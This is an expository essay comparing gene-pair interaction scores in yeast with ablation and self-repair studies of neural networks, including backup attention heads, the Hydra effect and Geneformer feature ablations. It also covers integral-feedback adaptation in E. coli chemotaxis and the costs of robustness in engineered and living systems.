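To say that two removals together are worse than expected, a geneticist needs an expectation. Let *f*(A) be the growth of a strain without gene A, as a fraction of normal growth, and let *f*(B) and *f*(AB) be the same for strains without B and without both. If the two genes have nothing to do with each other, each loss should reduce growth by its own fraction, whatever the other does, so the two fractions multiply. The genetic interaction score is the difference between the observed growth and this prediction:

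*e* = *f*(AB) − *f*(A)*f*(B).

Suppose that a strain without A grows at 0.8 of the normal rate and a strain without B at 0.7. The prediction for the double knockout is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If it actually grows at 0.10, then *e* = 0.10 − 0.56 = −0.46, a strongly negative interaction. The same two genes could have given other results:

| Relation between A and B | Predicted growth | Observed growth | *e* |
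|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Each partly covers for the other | 0.56 | 0.10 | −0.46 |
| Both serve one pathway, which the loss of B already shuts down | 0.56 | 0.70 | +0.14 |

In the last case the double knockout grows no worse than the strain without B, because losing B has already done the damage that losing A would do. The lowest score is −1, which occurs when each single knockout grows normally but the double knockout dies. Geneticists call this synthetic lethality, and the PARP drugs exploit something close to it.

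The score depends on the rule for combining the two losses. Losing A lowers growth by 0.2 and losing B lowers it by 0.3, so adding the losses predicts that the double knockout will grow at 0.50, while multiplying the two growth rates predicts 0.56. A strain that grows at 0.53 therefore does better than expected if we add and worse if we multiply. The two rules nearly agree when the losses are small, but if each single knockout grows at only 0.4, multiplying predicts 0.16 and adding predicts −0.20, which is impossible. So when a double knockout loses less growth than the sum of two large single losses, this may show only that adding was the wrong rule.

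### Nearly every pair of genes in yeast

Costanzo, Baryshnikova and colleagues (2010), in *The Genetic Landscape of a Cell*, measured this score for about 5.4 million pairs of yeast genes. They used an automated system to cross mutants of 1,712 genes with an array of thousands of deletion strains, then estimated each double mutant's growth from the size of its colony. About 170,000 pairs, or 3%, interacted, three times as many as biologists had reported before. Negative interactions were about twice as common as positive ones. The colony sizes agreed well with more careful measurements of growth in liquid (a correlation of 0.89). However, the screen found only about 35% of previously reported negative interactions, so a missing interaction on the map is weak evidence that two genes are unrelated.

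Six years later, much of the same group covered most of the genome. In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues made more than 23 million double mutants from 5,416 genes and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. They also included far more of the essential genes. Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, which leaves no strain to cross, so they used versions of these genes that fail in the heat and grew the strains at an intermediate temperature, where the genes work badly but the cells survive. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as the others.

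A score for a single pair is hard to interpret, because the two genes may affect each other only through a long chain of events. In the 2010 map, fewer than 1% of interacting gene pairs have proteins that also touch each other. Joel Bader recalls in *Molecular Systems Biology at 20* (Bheda, Hou and colleagues, 2025) that his team got around this problem in 2005 by asking whether genes A and B interact with the same other genes, rather than whether they interact with each other. Pairs that shared many partners were more likely to belong to the same pathway, and their proteins were more likely to bind to each other.

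Costanzo and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale. Each gene has a profile, a list of its scores with thousands of other genes. The researchers calculated the correlation between every two profiles and placed genes with similar profiles close together. On the 2016 map, genes with correlations above 0.4 tend to belong to the same protein complex (several proteins that work as one machine) or the same pathway. Correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 join these complexes and pathways into broader processes such as DNA repair, and weaker ones join the processes into compartments of the cell such as the nucleus. The researchers recovered this structure from colony sizes, which they could not have done by removing genes only one at a time.

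Biologists also used the maps to learn what unfamiliar genes do. *IPA1* is essential, so deleting it showed only that the cell dies without it. Its profile resembled those of genes that cut the end of a new mRNA and attach a tail to it. When Costanzo and colleagues weakened *IPA1*, the cells cut many mRNAs in the wrong place, as the profile suggested. In the 2010 study, three little-known genes, *PAR32*, *ECM30* and *UBP15*, had profiles like those of genes that deliver Gap1, a protein that carries amino acids into the cell, to the cell's surface. Deleting any of the three disturbed this delivery, a defect biologists could have missed if the profiles hadn't given them a reason to check for it.

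The same approach helped identify a drug's target. Blocking a protein with a chemical resembles deleting its gene, so the list of deletion strains that a chemical harms should resemble the profile of the gene whose protein it blocks. For one uncharacterised compound, the closest match was *ERO1*, which encodes an enzyme that helps proteins fold. Tests in cells and in the test tube supported the match, and the researchers named the compound erodoxin.

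But negative scores do not always indicate a backup. In the 2016 data, 63% of gene pairs from the same essential complex had a negative interaction, although members of the same complex usually can't replace one another. The likely reason is that the heat-sensitive mutations only weaken these genes, and a complex with two weakened members works worse than a complex with one. In nonessential complexes, where the researchers could delete genes outright, losing two members often had much the same effect as losing one. So a biologist has to know whether a mutation removed a part or only damaged it before interpreting the sign of the score.

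Removing genes in pairs can also miss backups. Costanzo and colleagues found in 2010 that genes with a duplicate had fewer interactions than other genes, and they suggest that large families of similar genes complicate the search. If a cell has three copies of a pump, it can lose any two and still work. Removing genes in threes would find such cases, but 6,000 genes form about 18 million pairs and 36 billion triples.

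Measuring growth also gives only one number per strain. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* describes how van Wageningen and colleagues measured activity across the whole genome in yeast strains that lacked one or more signalling enzymes. The most common result was what they called mixed epistasis, in which the same double knockout showed one kind of interaction for some genes and a different kind for others. Two parts can apparently back each other up for one purpose and not for another. Researchers who ablate parts of a neural network and record thousands of internal features should expect the same.

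### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Interpretability researchers found backups by accident. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" (*Interpretability in the Wild*). The right answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once. They traced this ability to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. At the end of the circuit, three "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it to the output.

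Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of these three name-copying heads, the name movers, with its average over other sentences. The model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Eight other heads in the last few layers, which had contributed little until then, had started to copy the name, and the researchers called them backup name movers. Two heads that normally lower the model's preference for the right name also lowered it less. Someone who ablated only the name movers, or only the backups, would have concluded that the ablated heads hardly matter.

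A year later Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar behaviour in whole layers of a language model with seven billion weights, while it completed factual statements. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. They calculated how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's answer, and they ablated the layer and recorded how far the score fell. If nothing else changed, the two numbers would agree. But when they ablated an attention layer, the score often fell by much less than the layer had contributed, because a later attention layer contributed more than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when somebody cuts one off. A general name for it is self-repair, the partial recovery of a neural network's output after an ablation because later components change what they do. (The model had not learned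 this from having parts switched off at random during training, since its developers did not use that technique.)

For an ablation study, the consequence is simple arithmetic:

measured loss = the component's own contribution − what later components make up.

A component can therefore contribute a lot even if removing it reduces the output only slightly. Later components compensate within the same run of the network, with every weight unchanged, so researchers cannot measure the effect of the ablation before the recovery begins. However, they can hold the later components at their pre-ablation activity and measure how far the output falls, which geneticists cannot do in a cell.

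GPT-2 small was already an old model in 2022, and both studies looked at narrow tasks. Researchers have since turned to removing several parts together. Mahdavi and colleagues first tried this on artificial systems they had designed themselves, so they knew the right answer. Their search discarded groups of parts that were safe to remove separately, then checked whether it was safe to remove them all together. The check never failed when the parts contributed independently, but it failed in 72.7% of cases when the system contained two parts and either one was enough. Without such a check, a method that discards parts as soon as they seem unnecessary will regularly go wrong on a system with backups.

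They score a pair by its damage *D* rather than by growth:

γ = *D*(neither removed) + *D*(both removed) − *D*(A removed) − *D*(B removed).

γ measures damage rather than growth, so its sign is the opposite of the yeast score's. A backup pair has a positive γ, since the damage appears only when both are gone. In the fly simulation, one pair among the three crucial neurons had a γ of −0.89. Removing either neuron destroys the walking rhythm, so removing the other as well adds almost no damage. Mahdavi and colleagues write that such a score is consistent with neurons in series, one passing its signal to the other, but does not establish that arrangement. They also tested 24 random pairs, and every score was exactly zero.

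### Every feature in one layer of Geneformer

The most thorough recent ablation study is of Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in about 100 million single cells. Geneformer represents each cell as a text whose tokens are genes, ordered by activity. In the study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (March 2026) ablated every reasonably active feature in one of the model's 18 layers.

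The features came from sparse autoencoders, which describe each layer with 4,608 features, only 32 of them active for any one gene. Kendiukhov took the 4,065 features of layer 5 that were active for at least one gene in a thousand, and set each to zero in turn while Geneformer processed 20 cells from a human leukaemia cell line. After each ablation, Kendiukhov recorded the features in layers 6, 11 and 17, and counted an effect as a connection, or edge, if the downstream feature changed consistently and by more than half a standard deviation.

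This gave 1,393,850 edges. The average feature had 343 edges, so ablating it affected about 2.5% of the features that Kendiukhov recorded. Half of the edges led to layer 6, the layer directly after the ablation, and 18% reached layer 17, the last layer. The distribution had a heavy tail, in which 72 features (1.8%) had more than 1,000 edges each and the largest hub had 2,138. Eight features had none. Kendiukhov compares these hubs with the highly connected proteins of a cell, whose importance biologists still dispute.

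Kendiukhov emphasizes that eight of the top 20 hubs (40%) have no biological annotation, meaning that their main genes match no known pathway or process in the databases. An earlier study traced only well-annotated features and would have missed all eight, which is a fair criticism of choosing features by their labels. But 46% of all features in the layer have no annotation, so 20 features picked at random would include about nine without one. Unannotated features are no more common among the hubs than elsewhere, and the paper's numbers don't support its conclusion that they "dominate" the layer's connections.

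The increase over the earlier study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), is also less dramatic than it looks. In the new study, Kendiukhov reports 27 times as many edges as the earlier 52,116, which he describes as coming from "30 features". Those edges came from 120 features in four layers. The earlier study also used 200 cells for each feature and, for three of the four layers, recorded more downstream layers than the new one. The complete map is still an advance because it shows what a typical feature does.

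In another experiment, Kendiukhov amplified 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, to test whether this would make Geneformer's output for an immature cell look more mature. Amplifying the three features in the last layer did so in every cell. Amplifying those in layers 0 and 11 mostly had the opposite effect. All the shifts were tiny, around 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale based on how similar the output is to typical mature and immature cells. The last-layer result is also unsurprising, because the model does almost no computation between those features and the output.

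The combined ablations are what gave the paper its title. Kendiukhov's earlier work had ablated 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathway and found that the effect of removing both was typically 0.74 of the sum of the separate effects. The new study did the same with eight triplets. Each triplet had one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11. In seven of them, all three features concerned the same process, such as cell division, and the eighth combined DNA damage with cell division. Kendiukhov ablated every combination in 200 cells and calculated

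*R* = |*d*(ABC)| / (|*d*(A)| + |*d*(B)| + |*d*(C)|),

where *d* is the change in a feature in layer 17, in standard deviations. The average was 0.59 for the seven triplets and 0.56 for the mixed one. Among 5,000 effects on individual features, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and only seven were clearly larger. Once two features were gone, removing the third usually made little difference. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is massively redundant, and that the redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

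### Redundancy, or parts in series?

By the logic of the yeast maps, this reading is the wrong way round. If two features back each other up, then removing either does little and removing both does a lot, so the combined effect is larger than the sum. That was the result for the name movers and their backups. Ratios below one are what we would expect from several other arrangements:

| Arrangement | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Ratio |
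|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups, either nearly enough alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| In series, A acting through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated, each halving what is left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Pushing in opposite directions | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The series arrangement is plausible here because the features in Kendiukhov's triplets come from successive layers and mostly concern the same process, so the feature in layer 0 may act through the other two. Kendiukhov's earlier study found chains of this kind. Removing a feature for DNA damage in layer 0 strongly reduced a feature for DNA damage in layer 5, and removing that one reduced a feature for the approach to cell division in layer 17. The third ablation may have added so little because removing the first feature had already silenced the later ones.

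Unrelated features could also produce such ratios. If removing any one of three features independently halves a target's activity, then removing two eliminates 0.75 of it and removing all three eliminates 0.875. Dividing by the sum of the individual effects gives 0.75/1 = 0.75 and 0.875/1.5 = 0.58, close to the 0.74 and 0.59 that Kendiukhov measured. The close match is partly luck, because Kendiukhov measured effects in standard deviations rather than as fractions. But the example shows that the ratio can fall from pairs to triplets without any redundancy, because large effects don't simply add. The autoencoder can lower the ratio further, because it keeps only the 32 strongest features and sets the rest to zero. Once a target has dropped out of the 32, no further ablation can reduce it.

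The ratio also does not account for the direction of each effect. In the earlier study, about 20% of the edges were positive, meaning the ablation increased the downstream feature. When one ablation increases a downstream feature and another decreases it, their effects partly cancel and the ratio falls.

Kendiukhov takes the near absence of larger-than-additive effects as evidence that Geneformer has no logical gates that need several features together. But a gate that needs all its inputs fails when the first is removed, so removing a second changes nothing and the ratio is below one. A ratio above one comes from a gate that works as long as any input remains, so its inputs back each other up. The rarity of such ratios, seven in 5,000, is therefore evidence against backups among these features, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's title.

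The title could still be right in one sense, because if two features carry the same information, adding the second to the first contributes little. Less-than-additive effects are a sign of redundancy when a researcher adds parts, but of something else when a researcher removes them. In the combination experiments, Kendiukhov only removed features. The earlier study even described the information as necessary rather than redundant, because removing a single feature usually weakened the features downstream.

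Eight triplets, from one network and one author, would be a narrow basis for either conclusion. We also can't learn much about cells from them. In the earlier study, Kendiukhov compared the connections inside Geneformer with the effects of turning down genes in real leukaemia cells. Across 282,250 pairs of genes, the connections correctly predicted the direction of the change 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

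These experiments would not be hard to improve. Choosing both features from the same layer would rule out their acting in series, because neither could act through the other. If the features are in different layers, a researcher could ablate the earlier one and measure the later one. If the later feature's activation falls, the two are probably in series, and if it rises, the later feature may be compensating. Weakening features instead of removing them would keep the targets away from zero. Testing random pairs would show what ratio to expect from unrelated features.

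Interpretability researchers could also copy the more successful half of the yeast work and compare whole profiles of interactions instead of interpreting each score. Layer 5 has about 8.3 million pairs of features, fewer than the double mutants in the 2016 yeast map. Kendiukhov's single ablations took 17.7 hours on a laptop, or about 16 seconds each. At that speed, testing all the pairs would take four years on that laptop, but less than a week on 300 laptops. The result might be harder to interpret than the yeast map, because a different autoencoder would divide the same layer into different features, whereas yeast geneticists did not have to choose their genes. When Kendiukhov switched to autoencoders also trained on other tissues, the share of edges between biologically related features rose from 53% to 69%, even though Geneformer and the cells were the same.

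## Why cells keep working when their parts vary

Few cells lose a gene outright, but every cell must work with varying amounts of its proteins. A bacterium may contain only a couple of hundred copies of an enzyme, so by chance one cell can have far more of it than a genetically identical neighbour. Knockout experiments can't explain how both cells still behave similarly. In 1997, theorists proposed an explanation for one behaviour, the way *E. coli* swims towards food, and experimenters confirmed its main prediction two years later.

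### How *E. coli* gets back to its usual tumbling rate

*E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that turn it in a random new direction. The bacterium tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, is rising, so its runs towards the source last longer. Biologists call this chemotaxis. If the concentration rises and then stays high, the bacterium almost stops tumbling, but returns to its original tumbling rate over about ten minutes. Biologists call this return adaptation. Without it, a bacterium that had reached richer surroundings would keep swimming straight and could not detect a further rise.

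The signal starts at receptors in the cell's membrane. An active receptor causes an attached enzyme, CheA, to add phosphate to the protein CheY, which travels to the motors and triggers a tumble. Attractant makes the receptors less likely to be active. Two slower enzymes then adjust the receptors. CheR attaches methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more likely to be active, and CheB removes them. After attractant arrives, methyl groups build up until they offset its effect.

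Biologists knew all this by the 1990s, but they could not easily explain why the return is so exact. The methyl groups have to increase by the right amount at every concentration of attractant. Earlier mathematical models did this with carefully matched rate constants, so in these models a cell with slightly too much of one enzyme would adapt badly. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a mechanism that needs no such matching.

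Their argument is easiest to follow in a reduced form. Let *m* be the average number of methyl groups on a receptor and *A* the fraction of receptors that are active. Suppose that CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate *V*ᴿ, and that CheB removes them only from active receptors, at the rate *V*ᴮ*A*. Then

d*m*/d*t* = *V*ᴿ − *V*ᴮ*A*.

At rest *m* no longer changes, so the two terms are equal and the resting activity is

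*A*\* = *V*ᴿ/*V*ᴮ.

The concentration of attractant does not appear in this result. With *V*ᴿ = 1 and *V*ᴮ = 2, the resting activity is 0.5. If attractant lowers the activity to 0.2, *m* starts to rise at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and keeps rising until the activity is back at 0.5. Halving *V*ᴿ, as if the cell had half as much CheR, lowers the resting activity to 0.25, so the cell tumbles less often. But adaptation is still exact. If attractant then lowers the activity to 0.1, *m* rises until the activity is back at 0.25.

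Barkai and Leibler's own equation allows for the limited speed of CheB, by replacing *V*ᴮ*A* with *V*ᴮ*A*/(*K* + *A*), where *K* is the activity at which CheB works at half its top speed. The resting activity becomes *KV*ᴿ/(*V*ᴮ − *V*ᴿ), which is again the same at every attractant level. The reduced form is the special case in which *A* is much smaller than *K*. Both versions rest on several assumptions:

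- Attractant changes a receptor's activity much faster than the enzymes change its methyl groups.
- CheR works at its maximum rate, however many methyl groups the receptors already have.
- CheB acts only on active receptors, and neither the attractant nor the number of methyl groups affects its rate in any other way.
- CheB's top speed is higher than CheR's, since otherwise methyl groups would pile up without limit.
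- Extra methyl groups raise the activity, and the receptors still have free sites for them.

Some of these assumptions matter less than others. Mello and Tu, in *Perfect and near perfect adaptation in a model of bacterial chemotaxis*, call the assumption about CheR's maximum rate questionable, and *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes CheR as acting mainly on inactive receptors. If it does, its rate might be *V*ᴿ(1 − *A*) instead of *V*ᴿ. The resting activity would then be *V*ᴿ/(*V*ᴿ + *V*ᴮ), or one third with the numbers above, and would still not depend on attractant. The essential assumption is that the rates at which the cell adds and removes methyl groups depend on the receptors' activity and on nothing else that attractant changes.

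Suppose this failed because methyl groups also fell off by themselves at a rate of 0.05*m*. With the original numbers, the resting activity would be (1 − 0.05*m*)/2. A cell that needs one methyl group per receptor without attractant and three with it would have a resting activity of 0.475 before attractant is added and 0.425 afterwards, so it would never quite return to its old tumbling rate.

Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller version with nine rate constants and three enzyme concentrations. When they randomly raised or lowered them all by a factor of two, more than 80% of the altered systems still came within 15% of perfect adaptation. They could also change most of the rate constants one at a time by several orders of magnitude with little effect.

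### Integral feedback

Since *V*ᴿ = *V*ᴮ*A*\*, the reduced equation can also be written as d*m*/d*t* = *V*ᴮ(*A*\* − *A*). The bracket is the error, the difference between the resting activity and the present one. Over any period, therefore,

change in *m* = *V*ᴮ ∫ (*A*\* − *A*) d*t*.

The number of methyl groups acts as a running total of the error. Engineers call this kind of control integral feedback. *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's mathematical model contains integral feedback, and argued that any mechanism that adapts perfectly without fine-tuning must contain it in some form.

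A car's cruise control shows why. Suppose it opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below the set speed. On a long hill the car needs extra throttle, which it gets only while it is going too slowly, so it stays too slow all the way up. If the controller instead keeps opening the throttle further for as long as the car is too slow, the car returns to the set speed and the extra throttle remains. In general, the correction has to continue after the error is gone, so it must depend on past errors. Likewise, in *E. coli*, the extra methyl groups remain on the receptors after the tumbling rate has recovered.

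### Changing the amounts in living cells

Uri Alon's group tested this prediction in a 1999 study by varying the bacteria's enzymes. In the main experiment, they gave a strain lacking the CheR gene a copy that they could turn up or down with a chemical. They added a large dose of aspartate, tracked the swimming cells on video, and measured precision as the steady tumbling rate without aspartate divided by the steady rate with it. A precision of 1 means exact adaptation.

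They varied CheR over a roughly hundredfold range, up to 50 times the normal amount. Between about 0.4 and 6 times normal, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the resting tumbling rate rose about threefold. Precision stayed at 1 to within experimental error throughout. The equation explains the change in timing. Just after a large dose of attractant hardly any receptors are active, so *m* rises at a rate close to *V*ᴿ, and a cell with twice as much CheR needs about half the time. Changes to other proteins gave similar results:

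| Protein changed | Amount, relative to normal | Resting tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB | 0.4 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB | 12 | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheB without its phosphate switch | about 1 | 0.74 | 9 | 0.90 ± 0.13 |
| CheY | 0.2 | 0.24 | 11 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
| CheZ, which removes phosphate from CheY | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 ± 0.14 |
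| Two receptors and four enzymes or signalling proteins together | 5 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

The CheB without a phosphate switch is the most informative case. In a normal cell, CheA adds phosphate to CheB, which makes CheB remove methyl groups faster. Many biologists thought this feedback loop, which is obvious on the wiring diagram, was responsible for exact adaptation. But cells whose CheB lacked the switch adapted about as well as the others, so this loop was not the one responsible. The results for CheY and CheZ also fit the theory, because these proteins act between the receptors and the motors. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* notes that robustness depends on the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups, not on this later part of the system.

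A strain with no CheR neither tumbled nor adapted. A knockout would therefore have shown that CheR is essential, but not that its amount hardly affects how precisely cells adapt.

The theory also explains an older observation. Genetically identical bacteria differ widely in their tumbling rates and adaptation times, which vary together, but the cells still adapt. Barkai and Leibler point out that one would expect this if the cells differ mainly in how much CheR they have.

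"Exact" adaptation is still an idealisation. The error margins in the table are as large as 14%. In *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues measured the signal inside cells with a single type of receptor and found that adaptation became less precise at attractant concentrations as low as 10 micromolar. In *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, replacing any one of a receptor's four methylation sites also reduced precision. Mello and Tu derived six conditions for mathematically perfect adaptation in a more complete model, and real cells probably don't meet all of them. But Mello and Tu also found that nearly perfect adaptation, which probably describes a living bacterium better, survives over a much wider range of parameters.

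So the explanation for adaptation is a relation among parts that holds for many parameter values. A biologist can better predict whether a cell will adapt by finding out whether CheB acts on inactive receptors than by measuring how much CheB there is. The same relation explains why the resting rate and the adaptation time are not robust. Barkai and Leibler stress that particular properties are robust, not a molecular network as a whole. Other wiring can protect other properties. The soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* has two additional feedback loops, and a mathematical model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* predicts that they also keep its resting signal and adaptation time steady. Anyone who calls a neural network robust should likewise specify which output stays the same and under which changes.

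### What robustness costs

Engineers had known for decades that feedback has drawbacks. In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002), Csete and Doyle, an anaesthetist and a control theorist, describe both cells and advanced machines as robust yet fragile. A Boeing 777 has about 150,000 subsystem modules, many of which help to control it. Without nearly all of these modules, the aircraft would have much the same lift, mass and cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but it couldn't cope with real weather. Csete and Doyle suspect that many genes play a similar role. At the time, biologists had classified fewer than 300 of the roughly 4,000 genes in *E. coli* as essential in the laboratory.

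Control theory gives part of the price exactly. Let *S*(ω) be the size of the fluctuation in a system's output, divided by the size of the disturbance that causes it, when the disturbance oscillates at frequency ω. If *S* is below 1, the feedback dampens the disturbance and log *S* is negative. If *S* is above 1, the feedback makes the disturbance worse. For the kind of system Csete and Doyle analyse,

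∫ log *S*(ω) dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. Any damping at some frequencies has to be paid for with amplification at others. For example, feedback that halves disturbances over one band of frequencies might double them over another band of the same width, or amplify them by about 7% over a band ten times as wide. Stronger integral feedback makes a system recover faster from a lasting change, but it also makes the system more likely to overshoot and oscillate. A good design puts the amplification where disturbances are small or rare.

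This law is about disturbances of different frequencies, so it does not by itself prove that cells must be fragile to every kind of rare accident. Csete and Doyle support that broader claim with examples. The immune system protects the body against parasites, but it can attack the body's own tissues when its controls fail. Another example, a Lego robot that avoids obstacles, is closer to an ablation study. The robot just keeps moving if its control system is removed, but a small bug in that system may steer it towards obstacles. Damaging a controller can therefore do more harm than removing it, and a researcher who only removes parts will underestimate the harm they can do when they malfunction.

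*Robustness and complexity* (Frank, 2023) describes how adding protection to a system can gradually make its older parts worse. The body has several defences against cancer, such as brakes on cell division and the self-destruction of damaged cells. If evolution adds another, a fault in an older defence matters less, so natural selection removes such faults less efficiently and the older defences get worse. The body then can no longer do without the new one. Repeating this many times produces a system no engineer would have designed, with many layers of protection made of mediocre parts.

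His clearest example comes from computing. Hard drives used to be expensive because they had to be reliable. Then engineers began to spread data across arrays of drives, with enough duplication that a controller could rebuild the contents of any drive that failed. Since a failure no longer mattered much, they could buy cheaper and less reliable drives. Something related happens in organisms that edit their RNA, changing one chemical letter, C, into another, U, before they make a protein. The editing makes mutations harmless if they put a C where a U should be, so these mutations accumulate by chance, and the organism can't lose the editing without making faulty proteins.

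Frank admits that convincing biological examples of the whole process are hard to find, because nobody observed the protection evolve and the parts then decay. The argument is simple enough that some version of it is probably true, but nobody knows how much of a cell's complexity it explains. It might also apply to neural networks. If a later layer corrects an earlier layer's mistakes, training puts less pressure on the earlier layer to be accurate. A network that works well would then contain components that look imprecise or inconsistent when researchers study them alone.

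### Repair without a replacement

Backup heads and the Hydra effect suggest that neural networks have some counterpart to a cell's robustness, but part of this self-repair has causes that are much less like a control system. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several families of language models by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They ran the models on the kind of text used in training, instead of sentences written for one task, and measured self-repair much as McGrath's group had for whole layers.

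When heads were removed from a Pythia model with a billion weights, tested on a million tokens, the model partly compensated for the loss of many of them. This self-repair was incomplete even on average, unlike the adaptation of *E. coli*, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer. No later head or neuron could have compensated for these, because the heads and neurons in each layer of a Pythia model work in parallel.

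The cause turned out to be normalisation. Before a transformer turns the final vector into scores for each token, it divides the vector by a number *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The transformer then divides by a smaller number, *S*′, which enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer,

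change in score = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's contribution.

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 rather than −0.5, so a 2% change in length has made up for more than half of the head's contribution. For one last-layer head in a smaller Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens to which the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output shortened the vector in 91% of these cases when the replacement came from unrelated text, in 99% when it was the head's average output, and in all of them when it was zero. Setting the output of another head in the same layer to zero sometimes raised the right token's score, even though that head had been adding to it.

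Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. But it is hardly a backup, because the final normalisation multiplies every token's score by the same factor. If an ablation has put a wrong token ahead of the right one, normalisation cannot restore the order. Researchers who measure only the right token's score will still count the effect as repair.

Another cause is what Rushing and Nanda call erasure, in which some neurons partly cancel what earlier components have added to the vector. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's score and later neurons subtract 0.6, leaving 0.4. If a researcher removes the head, the neurons have nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.4. By the usual measure, 0.6 of the head's contribution has been repaired, although no other component has taken over the head's work. Rushing and Nanda traced this effect to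 a small number of neurons, which differ from one text to another.

They also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, that each layer moves the vector slightly closer to the final prediction. Suppose the prediction starts 8 units from its target and each of three layers halves the distance, to 4, 2 and 1. The middle layer contributes 2 units. If we remove it, the other two layers reduce the distance to 4 and then 2. The result is only 1 unit worse because the last layer has more left to correct, so half of the damage is repaired even though no layer was a spare for another. This resembles a cell's feedback more than normalisation does, since the layers respond to the remaining error. But the hypothesis can't explain the repair of heads in the last layer.

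### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Neural networks can also keep working after losing much larger parts. In 2016 Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie deleted layers from trained image classifiers. When each layer added its result to a running total, as the layers of a transformer do, deleting almost any one of them made little difference. In an older design, where each layer replaced the output of the one before, deleting a single layer left the classifier no more accurate than guessing.

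Vedang Lad, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tried something similar with language models in 2024. After they deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token without retraining. Changes did the least damage in the middle layers and the most in the first and last. In the same year, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to about half the layers of some models, retrained the rest a little, and found only a small drop on question-answering tests. This is weaker evidence of robustness, because the retraining may have repaired the damage.

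The contrast between the two kinds of image classifier suggests that the tolerance comes largely from how the layers are connected. Csete and Doyle similarly think that the snap that joins Lego bricks, which they call a protocol, matters more than any individual brick because it lets builders change or replace the bricks freely. In a transformer, the shared vector may serve as the protocol. Most layers change it only slightly, so a layer can still use it if one change is missing or two arrive in the wrong order. The first layers may be harder to remove because they have to convert single tokens into vectors that later layers can use.

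Another possibility is that some layers do little. In 2025 Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts found that the layers in the second half of several language models contribute much less than those in the first half, and that skipping them has a smaller effect on later computation. If a layer barely changes the vector, the network doesn't need to compensate for its loss. Average accuracy on ordinary text is also an undemanding test, like growing yeast in a rich broth, because many tokens are easy to predict. A layer that matters only for rare and difficult texts would look dispensable.

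### Would anyone call it feedback?

*E. coli* takes minutes to adapt, while its receptors' activity affects their methylation, which affects the activity in turn. A transformer has no such feedback loop while it computes a single prediction. Each layer runs once, in order, so a later layer cannot change what an earlier one has done. It can correct an earlier layer only by responding to the vector it receives, and a limited number of layers remain to make the correction.

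A language model does have a feedback loop over time when it writes more than one token, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. The model can write a wrong intermediate result, process it again, and correct it a few sentences later. Experiments that ablate a component and measure only the effect on the next token cannot detect this feedback.

Even without a feedback loop, later layers may have learned to compensate for earlier ones. To test this, researchers would first have to subtract the repair that comes from the architecture, which they can measure by holding the normalisation factor at its original value and by repeating the ablation in copies with random weights. They could then vary the strength of a head instead of removing it, as Alon's group varied CheR. If they multiply the head's output by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 and the right token's score stays nearly constant,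 later components are holding it steady. If later neurons simply erase some of the head's output, the score would still change linearly with the multiplier, but less steeply than it would without those neurons.

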